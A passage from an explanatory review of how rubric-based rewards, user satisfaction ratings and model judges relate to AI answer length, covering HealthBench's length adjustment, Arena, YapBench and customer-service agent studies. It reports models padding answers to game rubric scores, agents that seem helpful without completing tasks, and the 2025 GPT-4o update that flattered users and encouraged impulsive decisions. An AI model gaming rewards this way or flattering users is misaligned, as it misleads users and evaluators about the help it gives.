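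The team used a regression to estimate how each quality's rating related to overall satisfaction when the other seven ratings stayed the same. Usefulness had an odds ratio of 2.53, meaning that one extra point went with 2.53 times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. A caregiver with a 50% chance of giving an answer the top rating would have a 72% chance if they found it one point more useful. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for the other qualities.

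| Quality | What it measures | Odds ratio (95% interval) | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Help with the question, such as next steps or urgency | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 72% |
| Thoroughness | Level of detail and depth | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 68% |
| Accuracy | Perceived correctness | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 64% |
| Readability/style | Tone, structure and formatting | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 64% |
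| Credibility | How believable the answer appears | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 60% |
| Empathy/warmth | Empathy and care shown | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 60% |
| Clarity | Ease of understanding | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 59% |
| Comprehensiveness | Breadth of aspects covered | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) | 51% |

Thoroughness is the depth of the information in a reply, and comprehensiveness is its breadth. A thorough reply to the ibuprofen question would explain why food helps and which stomach symptoms mean the user should stop taking it, while a comprehensive one would mention kidney disease, blood thinners and pregnancy. Thoroughness had the second-largest odds ratio, but comprehensiveness had no detectable effect of its own.

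A rubric made of many separate facts mainly rewards breadth, because each new subject can satisfy another criterion, whereas explaining one subject well usually satisfies only that subject's criterion. A policy could therefore earn many of its marks from breadth, the quality that did least for caregivers' satisfaction.

The odds ratio of 1.05 for coverage compares answers that caregivers rated the same on the other qualities, such as usefulness and thoroughness. If mentioning blood thinners made an answer more useful, the benefit would appear in the odds ratio for usefulness, so the 1.05 doesn't show that coverage is worthless. Each caregiver also gave all nine ratings together, and a general liking for an answer could have raised them all. The odds ratios therefore can't establish what would happen if a developer changed one quality and left the rest alone. The analysis also didn't test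 how satisfaction varied with the answers' word counts.

Among 415 negative written comments, 120 called an answer too long or slow to get to the point, the most common complaint, but 116 said an answer lacked detail. Among 443 positive comments, 159 praised an answer for getting straight to the point and 84 for being detailed.

Huang and colleagues argue that the two complaints are compatible. Caregivers who wanted more detail usually wanted to know what to do next and when to see a doctor, where the information came from, or why the chatbot recommended something. Those who complained about length objected to material that didn't help them decide. One described being overwhelmed by "fluff" while looking after a sick child. Several suggested a short first answer that they could follow up with questions, which a rubric for single answers cannot reward.

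Caregivers were also divided on disclaimers. They often welcomed a warning to consult a professional when the answer dealt with treatment, doses or serious symptoms. When the answer gave basic facts, some found the same warning patronising, and one said that routine disclaimers made every answer seem equally uncertain. This suggests that the disclaimers that raised the rubric score in the medical training run would have pleased users on some questions and annoyed them on others.

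### What people say matters to them

A developer might try to fix a rubric by asking users which qualities matter. Huang and colleagues asked the caregivers this before showing them any answers. Over 80% rated accuracy and credibility as having high or very high importance, and roughly 50% to 70% gave usefulness, thoroughness, comprehensiveness and clarity the same ratings. Nearly half gave empathy low or very low importance, and about a quarter did so for readability.

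These priorities differ from the regression results, where usefulness and thoroughness came first. The difference between usefulness and accuracy is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The evidence is clearer that caregivers underrated how much presentation influenced their satisfaction and overrated the influence of breadth. Developers who turn survey answers into rubric weights could therefore make a rubric reward breadth even more.

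*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Users ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted help with writing, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort the writing required had a correlation of about 0.6. Users ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, so their mistake was to think that urgency mattered.

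Users' answers to concrete questions may predict their ratings better than their answers to broad ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants first rated the importance of broad attributes such as factuality and helpfulness. They then held several conversations in which up to four models answered their opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. How they ranked the broad attributes against each other did not predict how much they rewarded length, but what they wrote about length in other conversations did. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

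### People who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones

PRISM also provides some of the best evidence that users like long answers. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. Of the twelve features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the text-matching rules caught only about a fifth of such requests.

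The median answer in PRISM was 57 words, which is very short by current standards. At that length, another sentence often adds something the reader wants. This may be why requests for more detail outnumbered requests for less by more than three to one, whereas the caregivers complained equally often about too much detail and too little.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The answers averaged 800 tokens, or very roughly 600 words, so short answers can't explain the results. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, which let the researchers estimate the appeal of length separately from the appeal of accuracy.

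| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | How often the average user picks the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |

Judging by the spread of lengths, an answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long. The estimates imply that the longer answer would beat the shorter one slightly more than half the time, even if the longer one scored 7 for accuracy and the shorter one had a perfect score. Overall, 9% of users preferred shorter answers, and the PRISM figures suggest almost the same percentage if tastes there follow a bell curve.

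The preference for longer answers also depended on the type of prompt. For prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on a scale derived from their content, the longer answer won 66% of the time instead of 60%. For prompts that scored one standard deviation lower, it would win about 53% of the time, which is close to no preference.

These results cast some doubt on the model judges in the medical experiment. The judges were told to penalise length heavily, which the average Arena voter doesn't do. The answers became 2.8 times as long, and by the Arena estimates this would have made them more popular if nothing else had changed, but the judges also found more errors and less relevant content.

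Both analyses assume that a given proportional increase in length has the same effect however long the answer already is, so going from 50 words to 150 would matter as much as going from 500 to 1,500. Such a model can't show whether readers lose patience past a certain length. It can only show that longer answers did better on average over the lengths people saw.

PRISM paid its participants, while Arena's voters are volunteers with their own prompts, but both groups compare answers. Someone comparing two answers has to look at both, so a long one takes little extra effort if they skim, and they may never act on either. A longer answer can also look better informed. PRISM's participants perceived longer answers as more factual, a judgement they could make without checking any facts.

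Patients may like detail as well. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital websites. Some called the websites superficial and praised ChatGPT for explaining more. But clarity was the most common theme in their comments, and the texts came from different authors, so the study can't isolate the effect of length.

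### People who use one answer

There is less evidence from people who rely on an answer. *Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery* describes a small group of patients who asked ChatGPT questions. More than half said it gave additional details, and most said they appreciated the extra information. Fifteen others said it answered only what they had asked, and only one of them wanted more. These patients seem to have been content with whatever length they got, which suggests that satisfaction ratings for a single answer may be an imprecise way to measure preferences about length.

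People under time pressure may prefer an assistant that says less. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), participants worked through 20 scenes of a time-critical task with one of two assistants that sent them alerts. One assistant left people to work out some references. Its users rated it helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the baseline assistant, and did not find the task more frustrating or mentally demanding. They also agreed more strongly that it told them what they needed to know. The researchers had expected people to be annoyed at having to work out the references. These results are for short alerts and may not apply to answers of several hundred words.

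*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students responded to an LLM tutor's replies. After longer replies, students showed less understanding and were more likely to become confused again. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after adjusting for length. This resembles the caregivers' preference for depth over breadth. But the study did not assign reply lengths at random, and a tutor may write more when a student is already struggling.

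Experiments avoid that problem. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites one by Wu and colleagues, in which longer dialogue and more information increased people's mental load, which in turn increased their intention to stop using the assistant. Earlier, in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), Huang, Lin and colleagues built two Slack chatbots on GPT-4 and varied the number of turns people went through before they finished between 0, 3, 5 and 7. The quality of the conversations didn't differ drastically, and participants had mixed reactions. Because the experiment varied the number of turns, it is only indirect evidence about how long each answer should be.

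In *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), 194 people discussed four health topics with Google's Gemini. Some could not change the answers, some could customise them if they wished, and some had to. Platforms offer such options to make an answer shorter or longer. Customising gave people a greater sense of control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found the source more credible and expressed a stronger intention to check facts. Despite the title, this is better evidence for offering a choice than for making every answer short, since the reported benefit came through control and not through length itself.

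No single length will suit everyone. The Arena estimates suggest that a developer who shortened every answer would displease most people who compare answers. Lengthening every answer would fail some of the caregivers, and a rubric score would not show either problem.

### What a request for brevity removes

A user who asks for a short answer may not realise what it leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this by telling models that the user preferred short answers, then checking whether the answers still included items critical to the user's decision. The test also tracked optional items. These are the results for three of the models:

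| Model | Median words, before and after | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478, then 84 | 88%, then 70% | 45%, then 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530, then 152 | 96%, then 89% | 61%, then 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258, then 144 | 94%, then 87% | 57%, then 41% |

All three models dropped a larger share of the optional items than of the critical ones, though the researchers had predicted that they would cut both equally. DeepSeek's answers became 71% shorter but lost only 7 percentage points of the critical material, so most of their length was unnecessary for the decision. Gemini's became 82% shorter and lost 18 points.

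Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter. For Gemini and DeepSeek, however, an answer written for a user who liked brevity was more likely to miss a critical item than an equally long answer written without that information. The difference was about 10 percentage points for Gemini and 6 for DeepSeek.

Users can't tell that an answer omits a warning if they never knew about it. They may rate Gemini's 84-word answer highly because it is quick to read, although it omits nearly a third of what the decision depends on. A checklist of critical facts would reveal the omission. So the kind of rubric that encourages padding can also protect users from answers that are too short, provided it contains only the items that matter.

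### Whether model judges can predict what users like

The medical experiments used model judges instead of asking users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested how well such judges predict real people's reactions. They built a research assistant that infers a profile of the user's interests from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor its work, and writes a report with citations. They recruited 21 computer-science researchers who already used such tools. In 90-minute sessions, the participants supplied five papers and three questions of their own and explained their ratings aloud.

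The participants liked 73% of the profiles, proposals and parts of reports they evaluated. The team sorted the reasons for disliking the rest into categories. For each common complaint, they paired every disliked output with two that the same user had liked, one of them chosen for its similar style. Four model judges saw the same material as the user, along with six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output.

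There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better. Giving them fewer examples or asking directly whether the user would be satisfied made no real difference. The test was hard because the outputs were matched and the complaints were often personal, such as a profile using the wrong terms for someone's field. A judge trained on many users' reactions might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an ordinary judge's opinion as a measure of user satisfaction, even when the judge has no rubric.

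The most common complaint about reports, making up 38% of the total, was that they were too vague and needed more detail. Factual errors and bad citations accounted for 10%. Yet on a separate benchmark that lists the elements a correct answer must include, a model judge had found that the assistant's reports covered 91% of them. The two results are compatible because the questions and readers were different. They also fit the distinction between breadth and depth, since a report can mention nearly everything on a list and still say too little about any of it for a researcher who knows the subject.

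### Satisfied users and failed tasks

Optimising for a judge that predicted satisfaction perfectly would still be a mistake if people were satisfied with answers that didn't help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) tested this by asking people which plan for solving a question they thought was more helpful, then giving them a plan at random. People did about equally well whether they followed the plan they had picked or one they had rejected. The researchers attribute the poor choices partly to superficial cues in the plans.

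*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with task success more directly. It used a benchmark of customer-service tasks for retailers and airlines, such as changing an order. One language model acts as the agent and another plays customers who range from cooperative to impatient. At the end, a program checks whether the agent has made the right changes in the company's database, so the measure of success doesn't depend on how the conversation sounded.

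Three people each rated the same 150 conversations from 1 to 7, without knowing the outcome or which version of the agent they were reading. They agreed well with one another, but their average satisfaction ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with success. They also rated respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether the customer would return, and none of these ratings had a correlation with success stronger than 0.17 in either direction.

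The researchers then counted a conversation as satisfactory if its average rating was at least 5. Of the 40 satisfactory conversations, 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate among all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction was almost useless for predicting the outcome. With only 40 satisfactory conversations, their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%. The correlation is more informative because it uses all 150 conversations. It is consistent with a weak negative relationship, or at most a very slight positive one.

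Model judges did better when their instructions told them to consider the outcome. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two sets of instructions on a larger collection of conversations with 25 agents. In one, the judge acted as a shopper who couldn't see the task or the agent's actions, and rated how the conversation felt. In the other, it acted as a supervisor who could see everything and had to consider whether the agent followed policy and resolved the request.

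| Who approved the conversation | Approved conversations that failed | All conversations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model acting as a shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model acting as a supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor's approval halved the risk of failure, while the shopper's reduced it only slightly. A rubric that names the outcome to check can give a judge the supervisor's advantage. Unlike in the study of research assistants, the models here predicted human outsiders' satisfaction with a conversation well, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85. But that satisfaction was a poor guide to whether the customer got what they needed.

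For some of the conversations, the researchers deliberately weakened the agent, in one version by cutting each conversation off after six steps. That version completed none of its tasks, yet human raters gave it an average of 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67%. Each average comes from only a few conversations, but the result shows how an agent can seem helpful at every turn without finishing the job. A developer who trained on such ratings could end up rewarding this behaviour.

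The sample probably makes satisfaction look less useful than it usually is, because it included deliberately broken agents and difficult customers, and the customers' personalities affected the ratings. Satisfaction was more informative when averaged over many conversations. The model acting as a shopper ranked the better agent higher about 90% of the time when two agents had clearly different success rates, but chose wrongly about 30% of the time when their rates were similar. The same problem could affect GRPO training, because the sixteen answers it compares all come from one policy and may differ very little in real quality.

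Bodhwani and colleagues looked for the same gap in mathematics tutoring. Of 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. This error rate is high, but it doesn't by itself show that the ratings were uninformative, because lower-rated conversations might have ended with a wrong answer even more often.

### Gaps in the designs

The raters in *GAUGE* were not customers. A customer whose refund never arrived would eventually find out and probably become less satisfied. The ratings therefore show that satisfaction is a weak measure when it is collected at the end of a conversation from someone who can't see the result. They don't show how people would rate an assistant after living with the consequences.

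The caregivers also read fixed answers to questions that somebody else had chosen, and they couldn't ask for more. A parent with a feverish child has less time to read, so the survey may understate the harm of a long answer in an emergency. Huang and colleagues analysed urgent and routine questions together, so their results don't show how much the ideal length changes with urgency.

People have little chance to discover in a single session that an assistant wastes their time. Even over the 20 scenes of *Must AI Spell It Out?*, ratings of the baseline assistant fell while those of the other assistant stayed level. A single rating at the start would have missed most of the difference. Over months, users might tire of long answers, or they might learn to skim them and stop minding.

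The detailed studies cover only childhood infections, computer-science research and customer service. Arena covers far more topics, but it records only a vote between two answers, not what the voter did next. These limits make it risky to apply one group's preferences to another, particularly since the value of length depends so much on the prompt.

The most serious gap concerns facts that users can't check. In the caregiver survey, "accuracy" means how correct an answer seemed to people without medical training, some of whom named commercial websites as sources they would trust. A fluent answer with the wrong dose could have scored well on accuracy, credibility and usefulness. To find out whether shorter answers serve people better, researchers would need to randomly assign short and long answers, some with known errors, to people with a real question. They would also need to record what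 those people did and how satisfied they were.

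## Evidence from deployed assistants and public benchmarks

Companies publish little about the rewards they use to train their assistants, but outsiders can measure how long the answers are and how they score on public benchmarks. Since 2024, several benchmark operators have concluded that long answers were getting too much credit and have made corrections. OpenAI's corrections are the most relevant to rubric training because they apply to medical benchmarks where a judge marks each answer against a rubric.

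### What HealthBench counts

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and the model under test writes the next reply. To grade these replies, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric has 20 positive points and one error worth −6, a reply that earns 12 of those points but makes the error scores (12 − 6)/20, or 30%.

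Arora and colleagues classed 39% of HealthBench's criteria as completeness, 33% as accuracy, 16% as context awareness, 8% as communication quality and 4% as instruction following. Completeness covers whether a reply includes all the essential and relevant information. An accurate answer may still be inadequate if it omits key steps, risks or next actions (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Length and level of detail come under communication quality (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Completeness therefore has nearly five times as many criteria as communication quality, which also covers clarity, structure and technical vocabulary.

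### OpenAI's length adjustment

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. It came with a length-adjusted score, which OpenAI now also reports for the older HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the adjustment by noting that longer answers may contain more valuable information but also have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians. It adds that developers could use length to raise scores without making a model any safer or more usable.

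If $s$ is the raw score out of 100 and $\ell$ the length of the final answer in characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - r\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}.$$

An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its raw score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The rate $r$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. It is 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that several physicians agreed on.

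According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company derived the rates by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. The adjustment is linear in the length of the answer, so the rate estimates how many points a model gains by giving longer answers.

For example, GPT-5.5 has a raw HealthBench score of 58.4 and writes 2,313 characters on average, so its adjusted score is

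$$58.4 - 2.99 \times \frac{313}{500} = 58.4 - 1.9 = 56.5.$$

The same calculation changes the order of OpenAI's recent models:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw HealthBench score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | −1.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | +1.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
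| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | +0.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest and most capable of the five, ranks third on raw scores and first after the adjustment for length. On HealthBench Professional it ranks first either way. The models' responses differ in length by only a few hundred characters, so the adjustments are small, but the raw scores are close enough that the ranking still changes.

### What the adjustment assumes

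Changing the 2,000-character reference length to 1,000 would lower every model's score on a benchmark by the same amount, so the ranking would not change. The ranking does depend on the penalty rate, and using a single rate assumes that every extra character should be penalised equally, whether it is the 500th or the 5,000th and whether the reader is a frightened parent or a specialist.

The length penalty rate also measures something other than the burden on the reader. HealthBench Hard is part of HealthBench, yet the same long answer to the same question loses 2.99 points per 500 characters in one set and 3.92 in the other, although the burden on the reader is the same. The rates differ because extra text earns different numbers of points on different rubrics.

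The adjustment therefore cancels the usual benefit of writing more, as in the twenty-item example when a flat penalty exactly offsets the value of each item and the score no longer favours any length. A model that writes more improves its adjusted score only if the extra text meets criteria at a higher rate than it did when OpenAI's models became more verbose. This is a sensible test for padding, but a long answer can still pass it. If a rubric has 40 positive points, meeting a criterion worth 5 of them adds 12.5 to the score, which offsets the penalty for almost 2,100 characters on HealthBench. A model could write an extra page to meet that one criterion without lowering its score.

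The adjustment is equally crude for short answers. An empty reply that met no criteria, positive or negative, would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. The adjusted score would therefore also be a poor target if a developer optimised for it without checking what the shorter answers had left out.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on assuming that scores rise with length at the same rate across different models. For each of six judges, longer answers to the same question tended to cover more of the rubric and score higher, with median correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But three sets of answers by Claude Sonnet 5, at about 520 characters per answer, averaged 0.868, while three sets by GPT-5.6 Luna, at about 230 characters, averaged 0.875.

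The longer family hadn't gained any points unfairly, so a correction for length can't be justified here as taking them back. It could still be justified as a penalty for taking more of the reader's time, because one family needed twice as many words to cover the same criteria. OpenAI gives both reasons, but it derived its rates only from the first. The answers in this comparison were also far shorter than most HealthBench replies, so the pattern might not hold at 2,000 characters.

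### A medical model with a known reward

KMed-31B is one of the few recent models whose developers have published both the reward and the length-adjusted scores. Heo, Han and colleagues built it from the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026). For questions from patients and clinicians, they first trained the model to imitate sample answers. They then trained it with a judge that read a prewritten rubric and gave one overall rating, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

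In the last rubric stage, a language model wrote a new rubric for each question after comparing the policy's current answers with answers from four other models. Every criterion had a positive weight, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Heo and colleagues then combined this specialist with others trained on exam-style questions. The training did not explicitly limit answer length.

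The comparison of the result with other models used GPT-5-mini as the judge, with the models' extended reasoning turned off. The lengths for HealthBench Hard can be calculated from the gap between the raw and adjusted scores.

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Approximate length on Hard | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
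| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

On raw HealthBench Hard scores, a 31-billion-parameter model beats two leading commercial models. After the adjustment, it trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 16 points. Its lead over its base model shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of the training disappears. On HealthBench Professional, where the rate is lower, nearly three-quarters of the improvement remains.

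The controlled experiments would predict this pattern. The model's accuracy on published clinical cases hardly changed either, rising from 75.9% to 76.1%, so most of the HealthBench gain probably came from what its answers included rather than from better diagnosis. But the rubric reward may not be the only cause of the extra length. The sample answers in the first stage came from a prompt that asked for missing information, explicit assumptions and corrections of mistaken premises, which all add length and can be useful. No readers rated KMed-31B's answers for this comparison, so the drop in its adjusted score doesn't establish that readers would dislike the answers.

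The change in ranking on HealthBench Hard also depends less on OpenAI's rates than the one on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B would fall behind GPT-5.6 Sol even if the true rate were only a fifth of the official one. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the adjustment and trails by 1.3 after it, but a rate 20% lower would put Claude narrowly back in front. OpenAI estimated the rate from its own models, and Heo and colleagues used a different judge from OpenAI's, so this second change is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

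Developers and evaluators don't yet agree on which score to put first. Heo and colleagues use raw scores in their main comparison and put adjusted scores in an appendix. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), which ranks 22 models on medical tasks, uses only the adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. It dropped the original HealthBench after a trial with eight models because the scores didn't separate them well enough. OpenAI also thinks the original is close to the point where noise hides any further progress by the best models, and recommends the Professional version.

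### Questions that need only a line

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that can be answered in a few words. Using such prompts avoids the difficulty of deciding exactly how long an answer to, for example, a medical question should be. The set contains 60 unclear messages such as "fix this", 126 simple factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and they dropped or rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing.

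A model's excess on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that baseline. The baseline for "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984, which came out in 1949." has 49, an excess of 36. An answer shorter than the baseline scores zero, so this measure, unlike OpenAI's adjustment, doesn't reward saying too little. The overall index is the average of a model's median excesses on the three kinds of prompt.

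Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and found that the wordiest had a median excess about ten times that of the tersest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, did best. The other models in this table also finished among the ten least wordy:

| Model | Excess on unclear messages | Excess on facts | Excess on one-line code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
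| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

Most of these models are concise on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5.2 nearly matches the baseline on code, but when a message is unclear it adds about 190 characters instead of asking what the user means. GPT-5 had the smallest excess of any model on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but did not rank in the top ten overall. These uneven results suggest that models learn separate habits for different situations rather than a general tendency to write at length, and that a flat penalty on length would not address those habits.

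When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added accurate details: its diameter, comparisons with other planets and, in DeepSeek's case, a description of the Great Red Spot.

YapBench provides stronger evidence that answers contain unneeded text than that users mind it. The researchers decided how long a sufficient answer was, and some people who ask about Jupiter might enjoy the extra sentence. The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct, because the researchers considered the questions easy for any modern assistant. They queried the models directly, without the instructions companies add in their own apps, so people using those apps may get shorter or longer answers.

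Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and the index was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, which is evidence against the idea that recent training methods have made all assistants long-winded.

### Leaderboards that correct for length and style

Operators of general chat leaderboards ran into the same problem before OpenAI did. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and a judge picks the better one. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto showed how easily changing the length of answers could manipulate the result. The same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be verbose.

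Their remedy was to estimate how much of each victory came from length. In simplified form, the model behind such corrections is

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma x,$$

where $\theta$ is a model's underlying strength, $x$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The leaderboard then reports what would happen if $x$ were zero. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, so the left side is about 0.4. If the difference in length accounts for all of that 0.4, the two models are equally strong and the corrected win rate is 50%.

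With the length correction, the concise and verbose versions of the GPT-4 model had win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%, a much narrower range than before. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Borisov and colleagues also describe AdapAlpaca, a later variant that needs less correction because it compares each answer with a reference answer of about the same length.

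Arena's votes also needed correcting for style. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to Arena's ranking formula. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default.

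The two corrections use nearly the same mathematics but have different justifications. A model judge that favours length for its own sake is making an error, and removing the effect brings the ranking closer to what people think. Arena's voters are people, so if they like longer answers, the corrected ranking is a less accurate record of what pleased them, though perhaps a better one of which model knows more. The formula can't separate a liking for length from a liking for the content that tends to come with it, so some of what it removes may be quality.

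### Shorter answers in ChatGPT

During 2026 OpenAI repeatedly presented brevity as an improvement. In May it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant as a more concise default for ChatGPT, with fewer "gratuitous emojis", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s new GPT-5.5 Instant makes ChatGPT smarter* (2026). In August it promised more direct answers, tighter formatting and less unhelpful detail in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Readers can compare these descriptions with measured lengths in the August release's system card, at least for health questions.

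| ChatGPT model | HealthBench length | HealthBench raw | HealthBench adjusted | Professional length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 2,894 |

Despite the description, GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers were 11% longer than its predecessor's, and those to clinicians were 21% longer. OpenAI updated the model in June, so the version it measured may not be the one it launched. Answers on other subjects may well have become shorter. The August model's HealthBench answers became about a fifth shorter, while its answers to clinicians became slightly longer, which is roughly what one would want from a model that adapts its detail to the reader.

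OpenAI reports that the August improvement on HealthBench was 3.6 points. Only 1.2 of those points come from meeting more of the rubric, and the other 2.4 are credit for shortening responses by about 400 characters.

The August announcement illustrates the change with a user who asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The old model answered in about 170 words, with bullet points on rain, wind and temperature. The new one uses about 70 words to say that the rider will probably stay dry but should bring a layer for the wind. The new answer is clearly better for the question asked, but it omits the old one's warning about high surf and rip currents, which the rider would need only if they decided to swim. OpenAI chose the example itself and published no user ratings with it, so it is evidence of what the company thinks users want, not of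 how satisfied they were.

### Inferring the reward from the answers

The evidence doesn't establish that deployed assistants write too much because developers trained them on rubrics that reward completeness. Human voters also favour long answers, so a reward model trained on human preferences could produce the same habit without a rubric. Sample answers, default instructions and a company's view of what looks helpful can also produce it. Short answers don't rule out rubric training, since a developer can combine a rubric with a length limit. OpenAI says it doesn't describe the length penalty to its models in their prompts, but length may still have affected their reward in training.

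Developers sometimes disclose part of the reward after something has gone wrong. The best-known case involved users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users excessively, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

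The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

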